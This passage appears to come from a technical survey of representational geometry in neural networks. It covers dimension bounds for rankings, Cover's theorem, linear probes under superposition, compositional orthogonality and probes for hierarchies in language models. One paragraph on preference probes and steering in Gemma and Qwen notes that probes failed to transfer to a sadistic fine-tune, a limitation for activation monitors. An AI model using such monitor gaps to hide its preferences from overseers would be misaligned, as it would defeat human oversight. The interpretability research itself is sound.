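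When there are fewer judges than items, the bounds leave open whether *n* − 1 or *n* dimensions are necessary, and both cases occur. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that any three judges' rankings fit in the plane if there are at most seven items, and describes three rankings of eight items that do not.

The theorem does not seriously limit a small group of judges, since a model with 4,096-dimensional activations has room for any rankings by 4,096 judges, even of millions of items. Small margins are a greater concern. If 100 judges rank 1,000 items at random and the judges' directions are perpendicular to each other, the scores of adjacent items in a judge's ranking differ by only about 0.0003 of the typical length of an item's vector. Noise would easily swap these items, but not items far apart in the ranking.

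### How many rankings can occur together

With fewer dimensions, we can count the rankings that one arrangement of the items allows. In the plane, the points equally far from two items form a line halfway between them, and crossing it swaps those two items in a judge's ranking. The lines for all the pairs divide the plane into regions, each with its own ranking.

Five items form ten pairs, and each pair has its own line. Ten lines in general position cut the plane into 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, but here the three lines for any three items meet at one point, the centre of the circle through those items. This removes one region for each of the ten triples, leaving 46. So at most 46 of the 120 rankings of five items can occur together in the plane, whatever the number of judges.

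For *m* items in *d* dimensions, the largest possible number of rankings is

|*s*(*m*, *m*)| + |*s*(*m*, *m* − 1)| + … + |*s*(*m*, *m* − *d*)|.

The Stirling number |*s*(*m*, *k*)| is the number of ways to arrange *m* objects into *k* cycles. In the plane, the formula gives 1 + 10 + 35 = 46 for five items and 1 + 45 + 870 = 916 for ten. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2022) traces the formula to Joseph Bennett and William Hays in 1960.

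| Dimensions | Rankings of ten items that can occur together | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9.5% |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 62% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Linear scores allow fewer rankings. As a direction in the plane turns through a full circle, each pair of items swaps order twice, so five items have at most 20 rankings and ten items have at most 90.

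A profile can fail to fit even if it has far fewer rankings than the maximum. Up to 18 of the 24 rankings of four items can occur together in the plane, but Escoffier and colleagues give nine that cannot. For those nine to fit, the dividing line between two of the items would have to pass through four regions, but a straight line can cross only three of them. Dvořák and colleagues cite a finding that at least 91.5% of the profiles in PrefLib, a library of real preference data, do not fit in the plane.

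### Error and precision in low dimensions

Thorburn and colleagues show that when the dimension is small compared with the numbers of judges and items, almost all profiles can fail to fit exactly. Such a profile might still fit well enough, so they also estimate the error by drawing a new ranking at random and comparing it with the nearest ranking that an already fitted model allows. In some cases the two rankings must disagree, on average, on at least 7% of pairs of items.

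That bound applies only if the model was fitted to at least as many different rankings as it can represent, and if all rankings are equally likely. People's tastes overlap, so a model of real preferences might do better. But the bound overestimates how many rankings can occur together. For ten items in the plane, the estimate is 13,122, while the exact maximum is 916. The error for random rankings is therefore probably larger than the bound.

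Thorburn and colleagues point out that text embeddings have about a thousand dimensions for a language of about 100,000 words, so the limits could matter if a system derives rankings from distances or inner products. They leave open whether the limits also apply inside a trained network, which could learn the exceptions separately.

Peters (2016), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, proves that in every fixed dimension of two or more, some profiles fit only with coordinates whose bit length grows exponentially with the number of judges and items. Profiles that fit in one dimension never need this much precision. Peters also proves that deciding whether a profile fits in a given dimension of two or more is NP-hard, and that no finite list of forbidden patterns can identify every profile that doesn't fit.

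Extra dimensions remove the need for such precision. With one axis per judge, the items' coordinates are whole-number ranks, and each judge's distance from the origin only has to exceed about *nm*²/2. For 100 judges and 1,000 items, that is 50 million, which takes 26 bits to store. A network that stores many rankings in two or three dimensions could therefore fail for lack of precision when a wider network would not.

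### A preference vector in two language models

A trained model may use less structure than these theorems allow. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a single preference direction in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, drawn from a set of 6,000 that included chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They fitted one utility per task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task prompt.

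On tasks outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 when the training set included no tasks on the same topic. A probe on the activations of a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the result does not come only from the content of the tasks.

In Gemma, the direction also controls choices. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's vector to the activations of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same length had no effect. In Qwen, the methods they tried did not produce a similar effect, so the evidence shows only that a probe can read preferences along a direction, not that the model uses it.

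They also prompted Gemma to adopt six personas besides the default assistant. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. But the assistant's probe, applied to activations under the evil persona, predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. Steering with the assistant's vector worked on the other six personas, raising the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95% on average.

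This suggests a way around the dimension theorem, which assumes that all judges rank the same fixed points. A persona prompt changes the tasks' activations, so a single direction can rank the tasks differently for each persona. In one test, the same probe direction scored harmful tasks 4.52 below matched harmless ones under the assistant persona and 1.15 above them under the evil persona.

The sharing is only partial. The correlation is 0.24 for the evil persona, far below the assistant's 0.87, and each probe is biased towards the persona that supplied its training data. When Gilg and colleagues compared Qwen's default assistant with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, almost nothing transferred either way, which is a potential problem for activation monitors. They also found several perpendicular directions that predict preferences, so the preference vector is not unique.

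The method cannot reveal cycles, because fitting one utility per task assumes there are none. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, the fit would give all three tasks the same utility, and a probe could predict those utilities perfectly. A high correlation therefore shows that a direction captures the consistent part of the model's preferences, but not how much of the model's behaviour that part explains.

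### Several orderings in one model's choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, directly tested the assumption that each item has a single utility. Seven open-weight models compared pairs of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, populations of US cities, and half-lives of isotopes. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

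If each choice comes from one utility per item plus independent noise, the choice probabilities must obey strong stochastic transitivity. This rule says that if A is usually chosen over B, and B over C, then A must be chosen over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

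Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, in which each choice follows one ordering picked at random. In most cases the mixture predicted comparisons of unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split across orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

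A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular facts.

The mixture also does not explain every inconsistency. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and item set, including three of the four sets for Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture had only one ordering. But according to the test for strong stochastic transitivity, one ordering with independent noise was not enough. Noise correlated across comparisons could account for some of the violations, and Chawla and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish it from multiple orderings.

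Chawla and colleagues' results show that one utility per item can miss a systematic part of a model's choices, which a single direction with fixed item activations would also miss. Their study covered only the choices, not the activations, so it doesn't show how the network produces that part. The network might have a direction for each ordering, or one direction along which the items' activations change between contexts, as they do between personas. The two studies also tested different models, so one direction might explain more of the choices in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B than in the other seven.

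The strength of a cycle can help distinguish the explanations. Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of A, B and C, so in a mixture of orderings the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most two-thirds. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 90% of the time each, no mixture of orderings could explain it, but an antisymmetric inner product or a majority vote over several utilities could. A more direct test would be to fit an antisymmetric inner product to the activations and check whether it predicts new choices better than a single direction does.

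## How many concepts can be read linearly at once?

A linear probe can sort items into two groups without error only if a hyperplane separates the groups' activations. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the share of all possible groupings for which such a hyperplane exists. Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) contains the theorem and credits an early proof to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, although people usually cite a 1965 paper for the theorem.

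### Counting the labellings that a hyperplane can separate

Take *n* points in *d* dimensions and assume that no *d* of them are linearly dependent, a condition known as general position. There are 2^*n* ways to label the points yes or no. A hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly

*C*(*n*, *d*) = 2 Σ (*n* − 1 choose *i*), with *i* running from 0 to *d* − 1,

of these labellings. Cover's proof adds the points one at a time. A separable labelling of the first *n* points always extends to the next point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if one of its separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Hyperplanes forced through the new point have one dimension less to move in, so *C*(*n* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*n*, *d*) + *C*(*n*, *d* − 1), and the formula follows.

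The share of separable labellings, *C*(*n*, *d*)/2^*n*, equals the chance that *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than *d* heads. The share is 1 up to *n* = *d*, exactly one half at *n* = 2*d*, and close to zero soon after. A probe with an adjustable threshold behaves as if it had one extra dimension, so at width 4,096 it can fit every labelling of 4,097 points and half the labellings of 8,194. It can fit more than 99.999% of the labellings of 7,800 points, but less than 0.001% of the labellings of 8,600.

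A linear probe in the plane can fail with as few as four points. Suppose a network has one direction for "the answer given is yes" and another for "the correct answer is yes", so that the four combinations sit at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The answer is wrong when exactly one of the two is true, which is called exclusive-or. To detect wrong answers, a probe (*w*₁, *w*₂) with threshold *t* would need *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. For the right answers it would need 0 ≤ *t* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 2*t* and contradict the first requirement. Of the sixteen ways to label the four points, only exclusive-or and its opposite fail, which matches Cover's count of *C*(4, 3) = 14 separable labellings.

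Adding a third coordinate equal to *x*₁*x*₂ makes exclusive-or linearly separable, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) argues from Cover's theorem that enough added dimensions make almost any configuration of points separable. But the new coordinates must be non-linear functions of the old ones, because a linear map into a wider layer leaves the four points in a plane, where exclusive-or is still not linearly separable.

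Real activations often violate general position. Four yes-or-no attributes with perpendicular directions put their sixteen combinations at the corners of a four-dimensional cube. A probe can separate 1,882 of the 65,536 labellings of these corners, compared with 3,882 for sixteen points in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data made up of low-dimensional pieces. Most labellings then stop being separable when the number of points exceeds twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one piece spans. If the activations of interest fill only a 50-dimensional subspace, this happens at about 100 points, however wide the network is.

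Cover's count concerns arbitrary labellings. For 82,000 concepts at width 4,096, hyperplanes can separate only about 2^23,500 of the 2^82,000 possible labellings. The categories of a taxonomy are far from arbitrary, and each needs just one labelling. The three-dimensional construction for trees, which places items along a parabola, can separate fewer than seven billion labellings of 82,000 items, but these include the one for every category in the tree.

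### Storing concepts and reading them back

An activation usually carries several concepts at once. A sentence may be in French, in the past tense and about a cat, and the probe for each concept must ignore the others. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Under linear representation, the activation is a sum

*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *zₘaₘ*,

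where *zᵢ* is the strength of concept *i*, between −1 and 1, and *aᵢ* is its concept vector. Under linear accessibility, each concept also has a probe vector *bᵢ* such that *bᵢ·x* is within ε of *zᵢ*. The question is how many dimensions *m* concepts need if any *k* of them can be active at once.

If concepts must be represented linearly but need not be read linearly, order *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. Of all the concept strengths that could have produced the activation, the recovery method selects those with the smallest total absolute value. With suitable concept vectors, this nonlinear method recovers every *k*-sparse input exactly.

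Linear probes need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that order *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough and that at least order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The lower bound assumes that ε is greater than √5·*k*^(3/2)/√*m*, a threshold of about 0.07 when ten concepts out of a million are active. With either kind of reader, the number of stored concepts can grow exponentially with the width, but linear probes allow fewer of them to be active together at a given width.

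The upper bound comes from nearly orthogonal vectors. When the probe for concept *i* reads an activation, it returns *zᵢ*(*bᵢ·aᵢ*) plus interference, which is a term *zⱼ*(*bᵢ·aⱼ*) for every other active concept *j*. Suppose each concept's vector has random entries of ±1/√*d* and also serves as its probe. Every vector then has length 1, and if no two have an inner product above ε/*k*, *k* active concepts cause at most ε of interference. Random vectors meet this condition with on the order of (*k*/ε)² log *m* dimensions.

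A yes-or-no concept can be read correctly if the error is below one half. With 82,000 concepts, the argument then requires about 181*k*² dimensions for *k* active concepts, so a width of 4,096 is guaranteed to handle any four. With a million concepts, it requires 221*k*² dimensions, and the same width is still guaranteed to handle any four.

Garg and colleagues derive the lower bound from the table of all inner products *bᵢ·aⱼ*. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most *d*. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Therefore, if *d* is too small, every set of *m*/(4*k* + 1) concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*.

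Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that so many pairs interfere that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2*k* other concepts. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those *k* concepts causes an error greater than ε, so *d* cannot be that small.

A lower bound of the same form holds when each concept is either on or off and each probe only has to put the activation on the correct side of a threshold. It also holds if an increasing activation function follows the probe, because the function preserves the order of the scores.

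A simple non-linearity can still help on average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rarely active concepts that share one dimension. A reader that sets negative values to zero recovers both with almost no unexplained variance as they become rarer, whereas every linear reader leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. If the concepts point in opposite directions, for example, they cancel when both are active. This breaks a guarantee for every input but hardly affects the average, because the two are rarely active together.

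For some arrangements of concept vectors, no method can always recover which concepts are active from the activation. For example, three equal-length vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other are as far apart as possible, but they add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that the activation is then the same when all three concepts are active as when none are.

### Concept vectors need not be orthogonal

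The theorem restricts the inner products between probes and concept vectors, but not those between different concept vectors. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the two vectors are only 37 degrees apart.

| | Concept vector | Probe vector | Probe's score on "cat" alone | Probe's score on "happy" alone |
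|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 |
| happy | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.67) | 0 | 1 |

A text about a happy cat has the activation (1.8, 0.6), and both probes return 1. Each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's vector, so there is no interference. If we used the "cat" vector itself as the probe, a happy text without a cat would score 0.8 instead of 0. The perpendicular probes have length 1.67 instead of 1, so they amplify noise by a factor of 1.67. This factor grows as the two concept vectors move closer together.

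Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme by adding a multiple of one shared vector to every concept vector and a multiple of a different shared vector to every probe. If the multiple is 3, any two concept vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, but a concept's vector and its own probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. All the concepts remain readable, although the proof uses 256 times as many dimensions. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must instead nearly coincide with its concept vector.

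### Typical inputs are easier than the worst ones

The *k*² bound covers every set of *k* concepts, including the unlucky sets whose interference all has the same sign. For most sets, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the total grows like √*k* instead of *k*. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out what follows for random concept vectors. If we fix a set of *k* active concepts in advance and there is no other noise, all *m* readings are within ε, except with probability δ, once

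*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*m*/δ).

For 82,000 concepts, an error of one half and a failure rate of 1%, this comes to 133 dimensions per active concept, so a network of width 4,096 can handle thirty active concepts instead of four.

Vompa also simulated random vectors in 64 to 512 dimensions, with up to 4,096 concepts and 24 active at once. When failures were rare, their measured frequency closely matched a calculation that treats interference as Gaussian noise.

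| Reader | Which active sets it must handle | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Every set of *k* concepts | order *k*² log *m* |
| Linear probes | A set fixed in advance, with high probability | order *k* log *m* |
| Sparse optimisation | Every set of *k* concepts | order *k* log(*m*/*k*) |

Vompa's guarantee assumes random directions, and trained networks may do better or worse. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. The networks arranged the vectors of words that tended to occur together so that interference between them raised the correct readings. This worked because the presence of one such word was evidence that the others were present too.

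### Trees as sparse sums

The edge-vector construction for trees is a linear representation in which an item's active concepts are the edges on its path from the root. A tree with *n* nodes and depth *h* has *n* − 1 such concepts, and at most *h* are active for any item. Garg and colleagues do not discuss trees, but their upper bound applies directly, so order *h*² log *n* dimensions are enough. For 82,000 nodes and a depth of 20, the random-vector argument requires about 72,400 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the 81,999 used by the exact construction.

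The lower bound does not apply to trees. Its proof relies on activating whichever *k* concepts interfere most with one probe. In a tree, these concepts are edges, and they will rarely lie on a single path. A tree with 82,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁰ sets of twenty edges but only 82,000 paths from the root.

The parabola construction shows that no such bound can hold for yes-or-no readings. For any placement of a tree, if we take the root as the origin and define each edge vector as the child's position minus the parent's, then each node's position is the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root. The parabola is therefore also a linear representation, and its probes read every category in a fixed number of dimensions, though with a tiny margin.

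The small number of paths also improves the upper bound for random edge vectors. For one probe and one item, the interference is an average of random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it reaches ε to 2·exp(−*d*ε²/2*h*). There are fewer than *n*² combinations of a probe and an item, so some choice of vectors works for all of them when

*d* ≥ (2*h*/ε²) ln(2*n*²).

This grows as *h* log *n*, the same order that You et al. proved for retrieving ancestors. For 82,000 nodes, a depth of 20 and an error of one half, it is about 3,730 dimensions. A layer of width 4,096 can therefore fit a linear probe for every category in such a taxonomy, as long as each activation describes one item.

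Activations that describe several items need more dimensions. If an activation adds up the paths of *r* items, up to *rh* edges are active and there are up to *n*^*r* combinations, so by the same argument, the number of dimensions needed is of order *r*²*h* log *n*. In the example above, reading every pair of items correctly would take about 11,100 dimensions. Most pairs could still be read correctly at width 4,096. The interference there has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and some category would wrongly appear to be present for roughly 2% of pairs at full depth.

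A trained network might avoid some of these errors because the concepts in a taxonomy are strongly related. If the "animal" probe also responds positively to the edge vector for "bird", this only raises a score that should be high anyway. It would be harmful for the "bird" probe to respond positively to the edge vector for "animal", because it would then respond to fish.

### Does generalising to new combinations require orthogonal concepts?

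These theorems allow concept vectors to overlap, but *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) identifies conditions under which they cannot. A model may have seen many pictures of cats on people but none of a person on a cat, and its probes for "cat" and "person" should work on both kinds of picture. The theorem concerns *q* two-valued concepts whose 2^*q* combinations can all occur. An experimenter trains linear probes on the model's activations for some of these combinations, using gradient descent and the standard cross-entropy loss.

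Uselis and colleagues impose three requirements. First, every combination must have a region of activation space that the probes classify as that combination. Second, probes trained on any permitted training set must classify all combinations correctly. Third, probes trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to every input. The permitted training sets are either all sets containing just over half the combinations, or all sets containing one starting combination and *q* others that each differ from it in one concept.

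Under these requirements, each activation must be a sum with one vector per concept, *x* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u_q*, where *uᵢ* depends only on the value of concept *i*. The change in *uᵢ* between its two values must also be perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent with this loss converges to the direction of the probe with the widest margin. If every training set leads to the same probabilities, all the training points must lie on the edge of that margin. Changing one concept then leaves the scores for the others unchanged and always moves the activation by the same vector. The probe for that concept points along this vector. Conversely, activations with this structure meet the requirements.

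The theorem implies that *q* such concepts need at least *q* dimensions. Uselis and colleagues prove that this minimum holds for any linear probes that classify all combinations correctly, even if each concept has more than two values. If we pick two values of each concept, the *q* hyperplanes between them must divide the space into 2^*q* regions, and *q* hyperplanes in fewer than *q* dimensions always produce fewer. The exponential capacity that Garg and colleagues found is consistent with this minimum because they assume that only a few concepts are active at once, whereas here all *q* can be.

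Uselis and colleagues tested these predictions on image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of one vector per concept explained 40 to 60% of the variance relevant to the probes, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models closer to the additive structure classified unseen combinations of concepts more accurately. This correlation supports the theory, but the additive structure fits only partly, and the experiments did not include language models that generate text.

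Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every training set to produce the same probabilities is an idealisation. They also assume that the network stays fixed and only the probes change. For hierarchies, the larger problem is the requirement that all combinations of concepts be possible. The concepts may be correlated in the training data, but each must be able to change while the others stay the same.

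A taxonomy rules this out, because nothing can be a bird without being an animal. In the small organism tree, only five of the sixteen combinations of "animal", "plant", "bird" and "fish" occur, and the larger type of training set needs nine. The smaller type needs a starting item from which each concept can change alone, and the tree has none. From "animal", for example, we can add "bird" or "fish" or remove "animal", but we cannot add "plant". The theorem therefore does not determine whether the step from organism to animal should be perpendicular to the step from animal to bird.

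The theorem can apply to attributes that cut across a taxonomy, such as the colour and size of an animal, if every combination is possible. It can also apply to a hierarchy that repeats the same distinctions on every branch. A clothing catalogue might divide garments into adults' and children's, then each group into summer and winter, then each of those into plain and patterned. The eight types at the bottom are all the combinations of three concepts, and three perpendicular directions are enough to represent them. However, this places the types at the corners of a cube, where the distances between them differ from those in the tree. A plain summer garment for adults and its counterpart for children are one edge apart on the cube but six edges apart in the tree.

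## What geometry do language models use for hierarchies?

Researchers first looked for trees in trained models by studying grammar, since every sentence has its own tree. In a dependency parse, each word except the root attaches to another word. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" both attach to "chased", so they are two steps apart. Hewitt and Manning fitted their structural probe, which measures squared distance after a linear map *B*, to these step counts across many sentences of newspaper text. They applied it to BERT and to ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks.

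To score the probe on new sentences, they joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted the edges that matched the correct parse. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the tree | Edges recovered | Correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
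| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer uses random weights to mix information between words. Its correlation of 0.73 suggests that word order explains much of the agreement, because neighbouring words are often linked in the parse. Training accounts for the rest, including more than 20 percentage points of BERT-large's edge recovery.

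These scores do not test whether the squared distances are proportional to the number of steps. Hewitt and Manning note that taking the square root of every predicted distance would leave all their scores unchanged, because the scores depend only on the order of the distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that this order is enough to recover the tree. It also reports that a conventional parser with equally few parameters recovered more edges than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, so squared distance is not the most accurate way to read a parse. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) observes that squared distance also does not indicate the type of a grammatical relation.

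Coenen and colleagues compared BERT's activations more directly with the exact squared-distance embedding in a note published through Google's PAIR research group. They applied the probe's matrix to the activations for single sentences, then projected the results into two dimensions. The pictures resembled projections of both the exact embedding and the approximate version with random edge vectors. A network could build the random version from local information alone, by repeatedly moving each word towards its parent's position plus a vector specific to that word.

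The match was not exact. In an exact embedding of an unweighted tree, every edge has length 1, but in BERT the average length ranged from about 1.2 for some relations, such as adverbial clauses, to 2.5 for others, such as passive auxiliaries. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they related to, as in "part of" and "same as". Coenen and colleagues suggest that distance within the sentence might cause such differences, or that BERT might represent a tree whose edges have different weights. Weighted trees also have exact squared-distance embeddings, so unequal edge lengths alone do not rule out an exact embedding.

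### From sentences to taxonomies

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) extended the method to word meaning by fitting probes to WordNet distances between nouns, and between verbs, in the same sentence. It also fitted probes to randomly generated trees to measure how much a probe can memorise.

Such a control is especially important when a probe is fitted to a single taxonomy. Suppose the items' activations are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more items than dimensions. Then for any tree on those items, even a random one, some matrix *B* maps the activations to points whose squared distances exactly match the tree distances. A good fit is therefore informative only if it extends to items that the probe was not fitted to. In the parsing experiments, one matrix had to work for thousands of sentences, including new ones.

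Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived a prediction from how a model chooses words instead of fitting distances. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of its last activation and a fixed vector for that word, called the unembedding vector. They define the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to the activation, makes animal words more likely without changing the relative chances of "dog" and "cat", or of "car" and "flower". The animal vector must therefore have the same inner product with the unembedding vector of every animal word, and a lower one, which they set to zero, with that of every other word.

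If *a* is the vector for animal and *m* the vector for mammal, Park and colleagues prove that

*a*·(*m* − *a*) = 0,

so the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the animal vector. The reason is easiest to see when each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Every mammal is an animal, so *a* gives mammal words the same score as other animal words. Its score for the average mammal word, *a·m*, therefore equals its score for the average animal word, *a·a*.

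The theorem also implies that the step from mammal to dog is perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal. Squared distances therefore add up along any path down the tree, as they do in the exact squared-distance embedding, although the steps may have different lengths. But the theorem does not fix the angle between the steps from animal to bird and from animal to fish. Three children could lie at 120 degrees to each other around their parent. With steps of length 1, the squared distance between siblings would then be 3 instead of 2.

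Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3, two open-weight models, using more than 900 WordNet concepts. For each parent-child pair, they computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosines clustered around zero.

### Does whitening produce the result by itself?

Before this test, Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that their average was zero and their variance was the same in every direction. Two posts argued that this step and the space's high dimension explain the result. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reported that near-orthogonality also appears where it should not, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* called the findings trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

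Suppose whitening made all word vectors perpendicular and equally long. We could invent a category that contains "teapot", "justice" and "purple", with "teapot" as its only subcategory. The category's average vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the subcategory's is (1, 0, 0). The step between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is perpendicular to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so this meaningless hierarchy passes the test. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which is close enough to zero for nonsense categories to pass approximately.

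Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the second version of the paper added two. One replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosines moved away from zero. Lee and colleagues find this contrast largely trivial. If *r* is the vector of an unrelated concept, *m·r* is close to zero, so *r*·(*m* − *r*) is close to −‖*r*‖², which is negative for any vector. For vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71.

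The other baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which preserves the sizes and nesting of the categories but removes their meaning. This baseline is more informative because Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the samples for a parent and child overlap only partly. If the word vectors were unrelated and perpendicular, and the child had half the parent's words, simple averages would give a cosine of about −0.24. The cosine can be near zero only if the words left out of the parent's sample also share the parent vector's direction. Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the test on Gemma in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. The cosines moved away from zero for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to it for the true hierarchy.

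High dimension makes the test much easier to pass than it first appears, but it doesn't explain the whole result. Lee and colleagues note that the theory applies only to the last layer, because it relies on the inner product that turns an activation into word scores.

### Linear maps from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They built hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only the facts that a model got right in a multiple-choice question, so the experiment covers how models represent hierarchies they can already use.

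Their method assumes that a model's computation from child to parent is approximately linear. If *s* is the activation for "Osaka" at one layer and *o* is the activation for "Japan" at a later one, a matrix *W* and a constant *b* should give *Ws* + *b* ≈ *o*. Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the tree, because the step from city to country might differ from the step from region to continent. They calculated *W* from the model itself by averaging, over eight examples, the rate at which the later activation changes with the earlier one.

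They then used a low-rank approximate inverse of *W* to map the activation for "Japan" to a vector in the space of its children, which serves as a probe for "part of Japan". To classify a new item, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest inner product with the item's activation. They tested this on branches of the tree that they hadn't used to fit the maps. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

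To find out whether the model uses these vectors, Sakata and colleagues also tried to change its predictions. At every layer, they replaced the child's activation *h* with

*h* + β‖*h*‖(*v*′ − *v*),

where *v* is the vector for the true parent, *v*′ is the vector for another parent and β sets the strength. They counted an intervention as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one, even if some third answer was more probable than both. The table gives the range across the four models.

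| Domain | Correct parent chosen | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 90–98% | 46–75% |
| People | 85–92% | 25–69% |
| Organisms | 75–90% | 12–65% |
| Locations | 70–77% | 55–65% |
| Research topics | 53–69% | 12–19% |

The maps could therefore recover parents on branches absent from their training data, though better in some domains than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps also beat a standard linear classifier in all five domains, even though the classifier's training data included some of the test branches.

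The interventions were less reliable. Sakata and colleagues could change Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but could not change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. Qwen3 14B, the largest model, had some of the lowest success rates, and the researchers suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear. When they replaced the multiple-choice format with simple sentences of the form "X is a Y", its success rate rose from 28% to 78% for people and from 12% to 47% for organisms. Some of the failures therefore reflect the question format rather than the geometry of the hierarchy.

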